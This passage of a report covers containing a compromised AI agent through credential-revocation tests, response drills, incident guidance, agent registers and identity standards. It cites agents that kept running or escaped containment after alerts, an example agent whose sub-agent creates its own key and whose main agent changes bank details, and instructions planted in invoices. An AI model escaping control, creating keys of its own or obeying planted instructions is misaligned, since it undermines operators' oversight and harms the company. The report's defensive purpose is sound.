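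| Path | Test | Result that shows the path is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Service account | Log in with the old password, then send the last access token to each application | The identity provider and every application refuse |
| 2. Mailbox | Ask for a new access token with the old refresh token, then try the last access token | The mail provider refuses both |
| 3. Accounting service | Read a test record with the old key, from another machine | The service reports an invalid key |
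| 4. Supplier database | Call the tool server as the agent, then log in with the old database password | The tool server and the database both refuse |
| 5. Cloud account | List one storage folder with the copied credentials | The cloud provider denies the action |
| 6. File store | Connect from another machine that uses the host's old address | The firewall blocks the connection |
| 7. Sub-agents | Present both tokens and the credit-reference key | All the services refuse |

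If the tool server is still off, the call in the fourth test proves little, so the team should repeat it when the server is back on. The team should also repeat the tests after any change that could reopen a path, such as removing the deny policy from the cloud role.

The team should then watch for attempts to use the cancelled credentials. An attempt from an unfamiliar address shows that someone has a copy, which suggests a stolen key or a captured host. An attempt from inside the company may come from a forgotten script or a sub-agent that is still running. It is better to disable an old account than to delete it, because some systems record less about logins to accounts that don't exist. A lack of attempts is only weak evidence that the intruder is gone, because they may have noticed the response or have another way in.

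Finally, the team has to search for anything created during the incident, including accounts, keys, grants, scheduled jobs, firewall rules and mail-forwarding rules. The search should go back to the earliest possible compromise, which may be well before the alarm, and include systems that nobody suspects yet. NIST warns that if a team looks for signs of compromise only on the known targets, the incident can continue elsewhere unnoticed.

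Suppose the invoice team finishes these checks at 13:00, including a search of the mailbox and file store for passwords that the agent could have read, and finds nothing more. The team had contained the agent by 11:21 but could not confirm this until 13:00. If an old email had contained a working password for another system that matters, the agent would not have been contained until someone replaced that password. In his column for SC Media, Katmor recommends that companies measure the time to verified containment, which here is 195 minutes from the alarm.

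### Rehearsing a response

A company can find out how long containment takes by rehearsing it. Discussion exercises are the cheapest kind of rehearsal. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment firm that works with intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about an incident involving a fictional AI system. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may disable the service account, but the company needs a technical drill on real systems to find out how long a revoked token keeps working. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with technical drills that test containment procedures and measure response times.

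A drill for the invoice agent could work as follows:

1. An organiser sets up a test copy of the agent with its own credentials for all seven paths. The organiser adds one more path without telling the responders, such as a key that a sub-agent created.
2. A small program sends a harmless request along each path every 30 seconds and records whether it succeeds.
3. The organiser raises the alarm, and the responders start work with only the tools and contacts they would normally have.
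4. For each path, the time to closure runs from the alarm to the last successful request. With requests every 30 seconds, this can be up to 30 seconds too short.
5. The organiser notes when the responders found each path and when they acted on it, which separates time spent searching from time spent waiting for approval or for tokens to expire.

Containment time is the longest of these times. In the invoice timeline, four of the seven paths closed within 35 minutes of the alarm and the average was about 48 minutes, but containment took 96. Reporting the average would hide the one key that kept the agent's access open. If the responders miss even one path, the organiser should record that they did not reach containment, however quickly they closed the others.

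The notes on each path show what to fix. In this timeline, reaching the accounting administrator faster would close path 3 sooner, but the total would stay at 96 minutes because path 7 closes last. Barring sub-agents from creating keys would reduce the total to 65 minutes, when the supplier-checking token expires.

Few companies seem to practise this. NHI Mgmt Group, a research, advisory and training organisation for non-human identity security, writes that many teams first face the problem after an agent has accessed systems or shared data, rather than in a test. Kovrr suggests that teams also use an exercise to check which record shows what the agent did, who classified the incident, and which of the agent's actions they could reverse. It considers these questions harder than stopping an agent, which it calls "a solved problem". That seems too optimistic, given that OpenAI found another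 version of its research model still running ten days after the alert.

### What the published guidance covers

SP 800-61 Revision 3 is the general US guide to incident response, and much of the later guidance builds on it. It defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. It lists disabling breached accounts under eradication, which comes after containment, and changing passwords under recovery, in both cases as examples. With a compromised agent, both steps need to happen earlier, because the agent uses its accounts and passwords to reach more systems. A team can do this and still follow the guide, which allows recovery work to begin during the response. But the guide covers incidents of every kind, and its response recommendations don't give an order for cancelling credentials or address tokens that still work after a revocation.

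NIST has considered whether to update SP 800-61, its incident response guide, to cover AI incidents. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson asked which incidents would justify new guidance (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Raunak and Cihon proposed two separate projects there, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). A team with a misbehaving agent may need guidance from both, because it can't tell at first whether an attacker is involved.

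CoSAI's framework recommends that teams first preserve evidence, then disable the agent's tools, tighten authorization and check that permissions are as narrow as possible. It has teams revoke leaked keys in the response stage but leaves rotating keys and tokens to eradication and recovery. Disabling an agent's tools stops the agent itself, but someone who has copied a key can still use that key.

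The non-profit software security organisation OWASP wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. The guide largely follows the NIST lifecycle and has separate guidance for attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers.

The US government published its first guidance on agents that act outside their instructions in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical preparation to public reporting. (Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) According to Inc. Russia, the response stage includes isolating systems, revoking credentials, rebuilding compromised environments and determining the extent of the damage. Another practice is to verify and strengthen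 containment before agents resume work. This might have helped OpenAI in July, when agents escaped again within two days of the server's rebuild.

These practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover "uninstructed" actions and treat an agent that follows a planted instruction as instructed. If the agent had changed the bank details because of an instruction planted in an invoice, the incident would fall outside the definition, but the company would still need most of the same steps.

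Mitiga's executive adds in TechRadar that the practices offer little guidance for outside victims, such as Hugging Face. They list the model, the software around it, the host and the network as layers to monitor, but omit identities, OAuth grants and API tokens. Although Mitiga sells incident response services for cloud systems, the omission matters because activity at an outside service may appear only in that service's own logs. In December 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued further guidance, this time for organisations that face AI-driven attacks, and called for faster containment, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

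NHI Mgmt Group gives one of the few explicit sequences for cutting off an agent's credentials. Teams first pause the software that runs the agent, then disable its workload identity, end the tokens already issued, and cancel any other short-lived secrets it can use. This would deal with much of path 1 and part of path 7, but the accounting key and the file store would need separate steps. In a broader column, Katmor advises teams to plan for tokens that stay valid until they expire and to verify that access has ended on every route they have identified.

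There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Saul draws on his team's experience with customers but gives no figures. CoSAI's case studies mostly cover attacks that researchers devised. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the October practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and NIST also drew on its own tests of frontier models. Neither was a trial of the practices in an incident. No one appears to have published measurements of how long containment took at an organisation that followed any of these documents.

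## Who is responsible for an agent's access

The invoice team spent much of its 96-minute containment effort finding access paths and reaching the people who could close them. A company can do most of that work beforehand, but only if someone is responsible for the agent. The agent can't fill that role itself. Otsuka and colleagues note that an AI agent has no legal personhood, so its identity derives from a person or an organisation. In April 2026 they found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

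### How companies manage employees' access

Personnel records determine most of an employee's access. When a company hires an accountant, the personnel department records a start date, a job title and a manager. The identity provider then creates an account with the usual permissions for that job title. The manager decides whether to approve any additional permissions. The identity provider changes the permissions if the accountant moves to another department, and closes the account on their leaving date.

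Many companies automate these steps with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that South describes for keeping access consistent with personnel systems. Managers also periodically review their staff's access and remove any that is no longer needed.

An agent has no hiring or leaving date to start or end this process. It also has no manager, so whoever connected the invoice agent to each system decided how much access it should have. That person wanted the agent to work and had little reason to limit its access.

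If the developer who created the accounting key resigns and the company closes their directory account, the key keeps working because the accounting service has no link to the directory. Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* describes this kind of leftover credential, along with identities whose supposed managers have moved to other work. By contrast, if the agent reads the mailbox under the developer's own grant, it may stop working the day the developer leaves. South advises companies to plan for transfers of ownership and not to tie an agent to a single user.

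Each department may also assume that another is responsible. According to DZone, a site for software developers, it is often unclear whether the identity team, IT or security owns a non-human identity, or who should retire it.

### What a register entry should contain

A register of agents should let a responder act when the people who built the agent are unavailable. Each entry needs a named owner, a purpose, every access path, the work that depends on each path, and a tested way to switch the agent off.

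The owner must have the authority to stop the agent and accept the consequences. For the invoice agent, the owner is probably the head of accounts payable rather than the developer, because accounts payable would have to enter invoices by hand during an outage. The entry should also name a deputy and a technical contact.

The purpose should include what the agent must not do, so that a reviewer has a basis for calling a permission excessive. If the agent serves a whole department, the entry should also state whose permissions limit it. South finds no popular protocol for agents that work for several people with different permissions, and recommends matching an agent's access to that of the people who will see its output.

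For each access path, responders need to know where to cancel it, who can do so and what will keep working afterward. They also need to know what else will stop, so that disruptions in other departments, such as purchasing, don't surprise them.

Recording the model and its version is also useful. South wants services to use such details when they set an agent's permissions. When the fault lies in the model, as at OpenAI in July, responders can also use them to find every agent that runs on that model.

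The invoice agent's entry might have looked like this on the morning of the incident. The names, dates and test results are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of accounts payable; deputy Owen Pryce |
| Technical contact | Platform engineering, on-call phone |
| Purpose | Read suppliers' invoices, match them to purchase orders, enter them in the accounting service and file copies. Must not change suppliers' bank details |
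| Parts | Main agent, text-extraction sub-agent, supplier-checking sub-agent; model name and version; host name |
| Work that depends on it | Daily invoice entry; month-end accounts |
| Off switch | Suspend all three agents, pause their scheduled jobs, isolate the host. The owner, the deputy or the security lead on duty may order this |
| Last test | 3 September: all three agents stopped within four minutes |
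| Next review | 1 December |
| End date | 30 June, unless the owner renews it |

The access paths need a table of their own.

| Path | Where to cancel it, and who can | What else stops | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Service account | Company directory; security team | Nightly order export; supplier-facing agent | Issued tokens, up to 60 minutes |
| 2. Mailbox grant | Mail provider's console; mail administrators | Nothing | The last access token, about five minutes |
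| 3. Accounting API key | Accounting service's settings page; its administrator or a named deputy | Nothing | Payments already scheduled |
| 4. Supplier database | Tool server and database; database administrators | Purchasing department's supplier updates | Open connections |
| 5. Cloud role | Cloud permission system; cloud team | Any other program that uses the role | Copied credentials, if the team only removes the role from the host |
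| 6. File store | Firewall; network team | Other programs on the host that read the store | Open connections |
| 7. Sub-agents' tokens | Identity provider, then the list of keys at each service that accepts the tokens, including the credit-reference service | Nothing | Tokens, up to 60 minutes; any keys the sub-agents created |

No register could have listed the credit-reference key, because the sub-agent created it at 09:52 that morning. But responders can use the last row to see where to look for such a key. If they had deleted it by 10:30 and found no others when the sub-agent's token expired at 10:50, containment would have taken 65 minutes instead of 96.

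The register is also useful to an intruder, since it lists everything the agent can reach. It should contain no passwords or keys, and few people should be able to read it. Responders need a copy they can open without the identity provider, in case they have to shut part of that provider down.

An agent's entry in the register becomes wrong when someone adds a tool server without recording it. A company can tell its administrators to refuse new grants and accounts for any agent without an entry, but a developer may still create an API key without involving them. So someone has to compare the register with the agents' configurations and connection logs. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST note that agents run by employees on their own laptops make a central record of identities difficult to maintain.

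### What separate identities, reviews and removal cost

Giving each agent its own identity avoids the problems of shared accounts described earlier. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) warns against reusing an identity for a second purpose, and against letting developers or administrators use a program's credentials for manual work. When someone abuses a credential shared in these ways, it is hard to tell who is accountable.

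If each agent has its own identity, a company with 40 agents that each use five systems would have 200 accounts instead of perhaps five shared ones, and each account would need credentials and an owner. Workload identities remove many of the stored secrets, but only in systems that accept them. Moving to separate identities would be a large change for most companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% for the share of organisations that treat agents as independent identities.

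The company also has to decide what counts as one agent. Nobody could maintain an entry for every workload, so it is more practical to give each configured agent one entry and one owner, and to log each run under its own identifier. Responders can then stop a single run or all of them.

If the 40 agents have seven paths each and a reviewer spends five minutes on each path, one round of periodic review takes about 23 hours of staff time. The larger risk is that reviewers stop paying attention. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many access requests from agents learn to click "allow" without thinking, and managers with hundreds of paths to confirm may well do the same.

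A review can be shorter if it covers only the paths that have changed or gone unused since the last one. But an unused path may still be necessary. The invoice agent, for example, might open the previous year's files only when the company closes its accounts. A quarterly review comes too late for an agent that gained a new tool server the day after the previous review, so a new tool, owner or model version should prompt its own review.

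When a project ends, the company should remove the agent's identity as well as cancel its credentials. South distinguishes the two because a revoked identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which someone could later revive. Removal has several steps:

1. Delete the agent's identity at the identity provider, which should also invalidate its credentials there.
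2. Notify every connected service, so that each one deletes its own record of the agent.
3. Remove the agent from access lists, including firewall rules.
4. Transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned, such as files and scheduled jobs.

An experimental extension to SCIM would support the first two steps. It defines a type of record for agents, with owners and group memberships, and a single delete command would pass to the connected services. Services that don't use SCIM would need separate work. For the invoice agent, these include the file store and may include the accounting service.

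The main risk of removal is an outage if something unlisted still depends on the agent. A company can reduce this risk by disabling the identity for a month before deleting it. South also recommends removal when an agent is compromised, but a team should keep the disabled identity until the investigation is over.

The end date in the register serves the same purpose as an employee's leaving date. The company disables the agent on that date unless the owner has renewed it. An owner who misses the reminder may cause an outage, but the company will at least find out that nobody was looking after the agent.

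### Whether agents are a new class of identity

Few specialists defend letting agents use people's passwords, but specialists disagree about whether an agent needs a new kind of identity record or only better use of the identities that programs already have.

In an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, South argues that agents need a new kind of identity because traditional service accounts can't handle agents that come and go, cross company boundaries and act for different people. Under this proposal, an agent's identity would include its model, version and capabilities, and a service at another company could verify it. Several vendors now sell products that take this approach, including Microsoft Entra Agent ID. According to South, these products aim to let a company discover, approve and audit agents with procedures like those for employees.

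Other companies have asked the US government for something similar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) examines responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. It lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the respondents that called for verifiable credentials for each agent and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity or security products and would benefit from such a requirement.

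A new record helps only with systems that recognise it. Even if the invoice company registered its agent in Entra Agent ID, the accounting service would still accept the API key it had issued. South also warns that vendors' agent identity systems work poorly together. If every vendor has its own system, one agent might need dozens of identities, and a security team would have more places to search.

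Supporters of existing standards reply that an agent is a program making requests, and that engineers already know how to identify programs. They point to SPIFFE, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group, which is extending workload identity across systems. Fisher and Galluzzo likewise argue that SPIFFE and OAuth can meet many of the needs of agents inside companies. They trace the common failures to old bad habits, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire. On this view, companies can start fixing these problems now, without waiting for a new class of identity.

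The best reply concerns agents that work across companies. SPIFFE establishes a program's identity by inspecting the infrastructure it runs on, which South points out an outside service can't see. A reader from Hushmesh, which is developing its own identity architecture, says in a comment on the NIST post that each outside service must also trust the operator's staff, key management and other systems. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several companies work together. Otsuka and colleagues add that SPIFFE and WIMSE establish only an agent's identity, not what it may do.

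South expects most companies to start with an "enhanced service account", an ordinary workload identity with details about the agent added. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and permissions, built on existing protocols. The two camps differ mostly in terminology when an agent works inside one company, but they differ in substance when it works across companies, and neither has a widely deployed solution for that case.

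A third group thinks both camps overlook what an agent does with its access. The invoice agent changed the bank details with genuine credentials, so a better identity would not have stopped it. Another reader of the NIST post writes, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They say access control governs only the data. They call control over the other three "action control", which applies when the agent acts.

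South describes how a company can make such a check. Suppose the invoice agent sends a request to change a supplier's bank details. A gateway in front of the accounting service intercepts the request and queries a separate decision service, which can identify the agent and whoever it acts for. The decision service applies rules like a broker's and can hold unusual requests for a person to approve. Other checks can change what passes through, for example by masking personal details in a customer record before it reaches the model.

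Run-time checks still depend on identity, because the decision service has to identify the calling agent before it can apply that agent's rules. An agent may also be able to bypass these checks, as it may with a broker. Rules can't always separate fraudulent requests from legitimate ones, because suppliers do change banks and a planted instruction can produce a request that looks exactly like a real one.

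Asking a person to decide the doubtful cases brings back the problem of too many approvals. South suggests CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a standard that lets an agent ask for approval on the user's phone and continue other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of requests agents make. Approval is more workable if the company reserves it for a few serious actions, such as changes to bank details.

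At the invoice company, a rule against changing bank details could have prevented the first harmful change. The rule would not have helped the team find the agent's other credentials, so the company also needs a way to locate them.

### What current documents require

Companies have plenty of advice about agents' access but little binding law. OWASP's Non-Human Identities Top 10, a voluntary list published in 2025, ranks improper offboarding first, ahead of leaked secrets and vulnerable outside services. The list also includes excessive privileges, long-lived secrets, reuse of identities and human use of them, according to Takeyama's unofficial translation, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*. Skverer (2025) reports in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that the list's contributors came from five security companies and drew on breach data, industry reports and their own experience.

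Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* accepts the risks on that list but objects to companies treating these identities as accounts to inventory and review. It argues that the identities use their authority continuously, often with no clear owner and across systems that no single team understands. This criticism is fair for a register that lists only accounts, but less convincing for one that also records owners, dependent work and network routes.

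In December 2025, OWASP published a second voluntary list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, with help from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Its entry ASI03, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", covers agents that act far beyond their intended scope, for example with leaked credentials, according to OWASP's accompanying announcement (2025). Aikido, a security vendor, summarises the recommended measures as short-lived credentials, permissions limited to a task, a separate identity for each agent and an authorization check on every action. The entry therefore recommends both identity controls and run-time checks. Otsuka and colleagues note that the list gives mitigations but doesn't define an identity protocol.

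The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems with industry, has not yet published a guide to agent identity. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the work as a potential project and invited comments on a rolling basis. NCCoE had released a summary of the responses but had not decided whether to build a demonstration. The project places no requirements on companies.

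Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law but does not apply yet. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, which includes being able to stop it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

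An agent that processes suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't mention credentials, so an operator could have a working stop button and still leave the agent's keys valid at other companies. South adds that people can't approve every action of a high-risk agent, since one user may have dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. Oversight will have to rely partly on rules that people set in advance.

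### Whether these measures shorten containment

The documents support their advice with reasoning and past breaches, not with measured containment times. Fisher and Galluzzo give no data on how quickly companies with separate agent identities stop an incident. OWASP ranked the risks to non-human identities by how easily an attacker can exploit them, how much damage they can do, how common they are and how hard they are to detect, but Skverer lists no criterion for how long a team needs to fix them.

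The Grafana Labs incident gives some indirect support for keeping a register of credentials, because a complete one might have kept the company from missing the credential that an attacker later used. The incident doesn't show that a register would have helped, though, since the company may have had that credential on a list and wrongly judged it safe.

A company can use the drill described earlier to test whether a register entry saves responders time. One group would work with the agent's entry and another without it, on copies of the same agent with the same hidden path. The groups need different people, because anyone who had already done the exercise would remember where the keys were. The company should repeat the comparison with several agents, since a single result may depend on who was on duty. It should also compare the hours staff spend keeping the entries up to date with the minutes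 saved.
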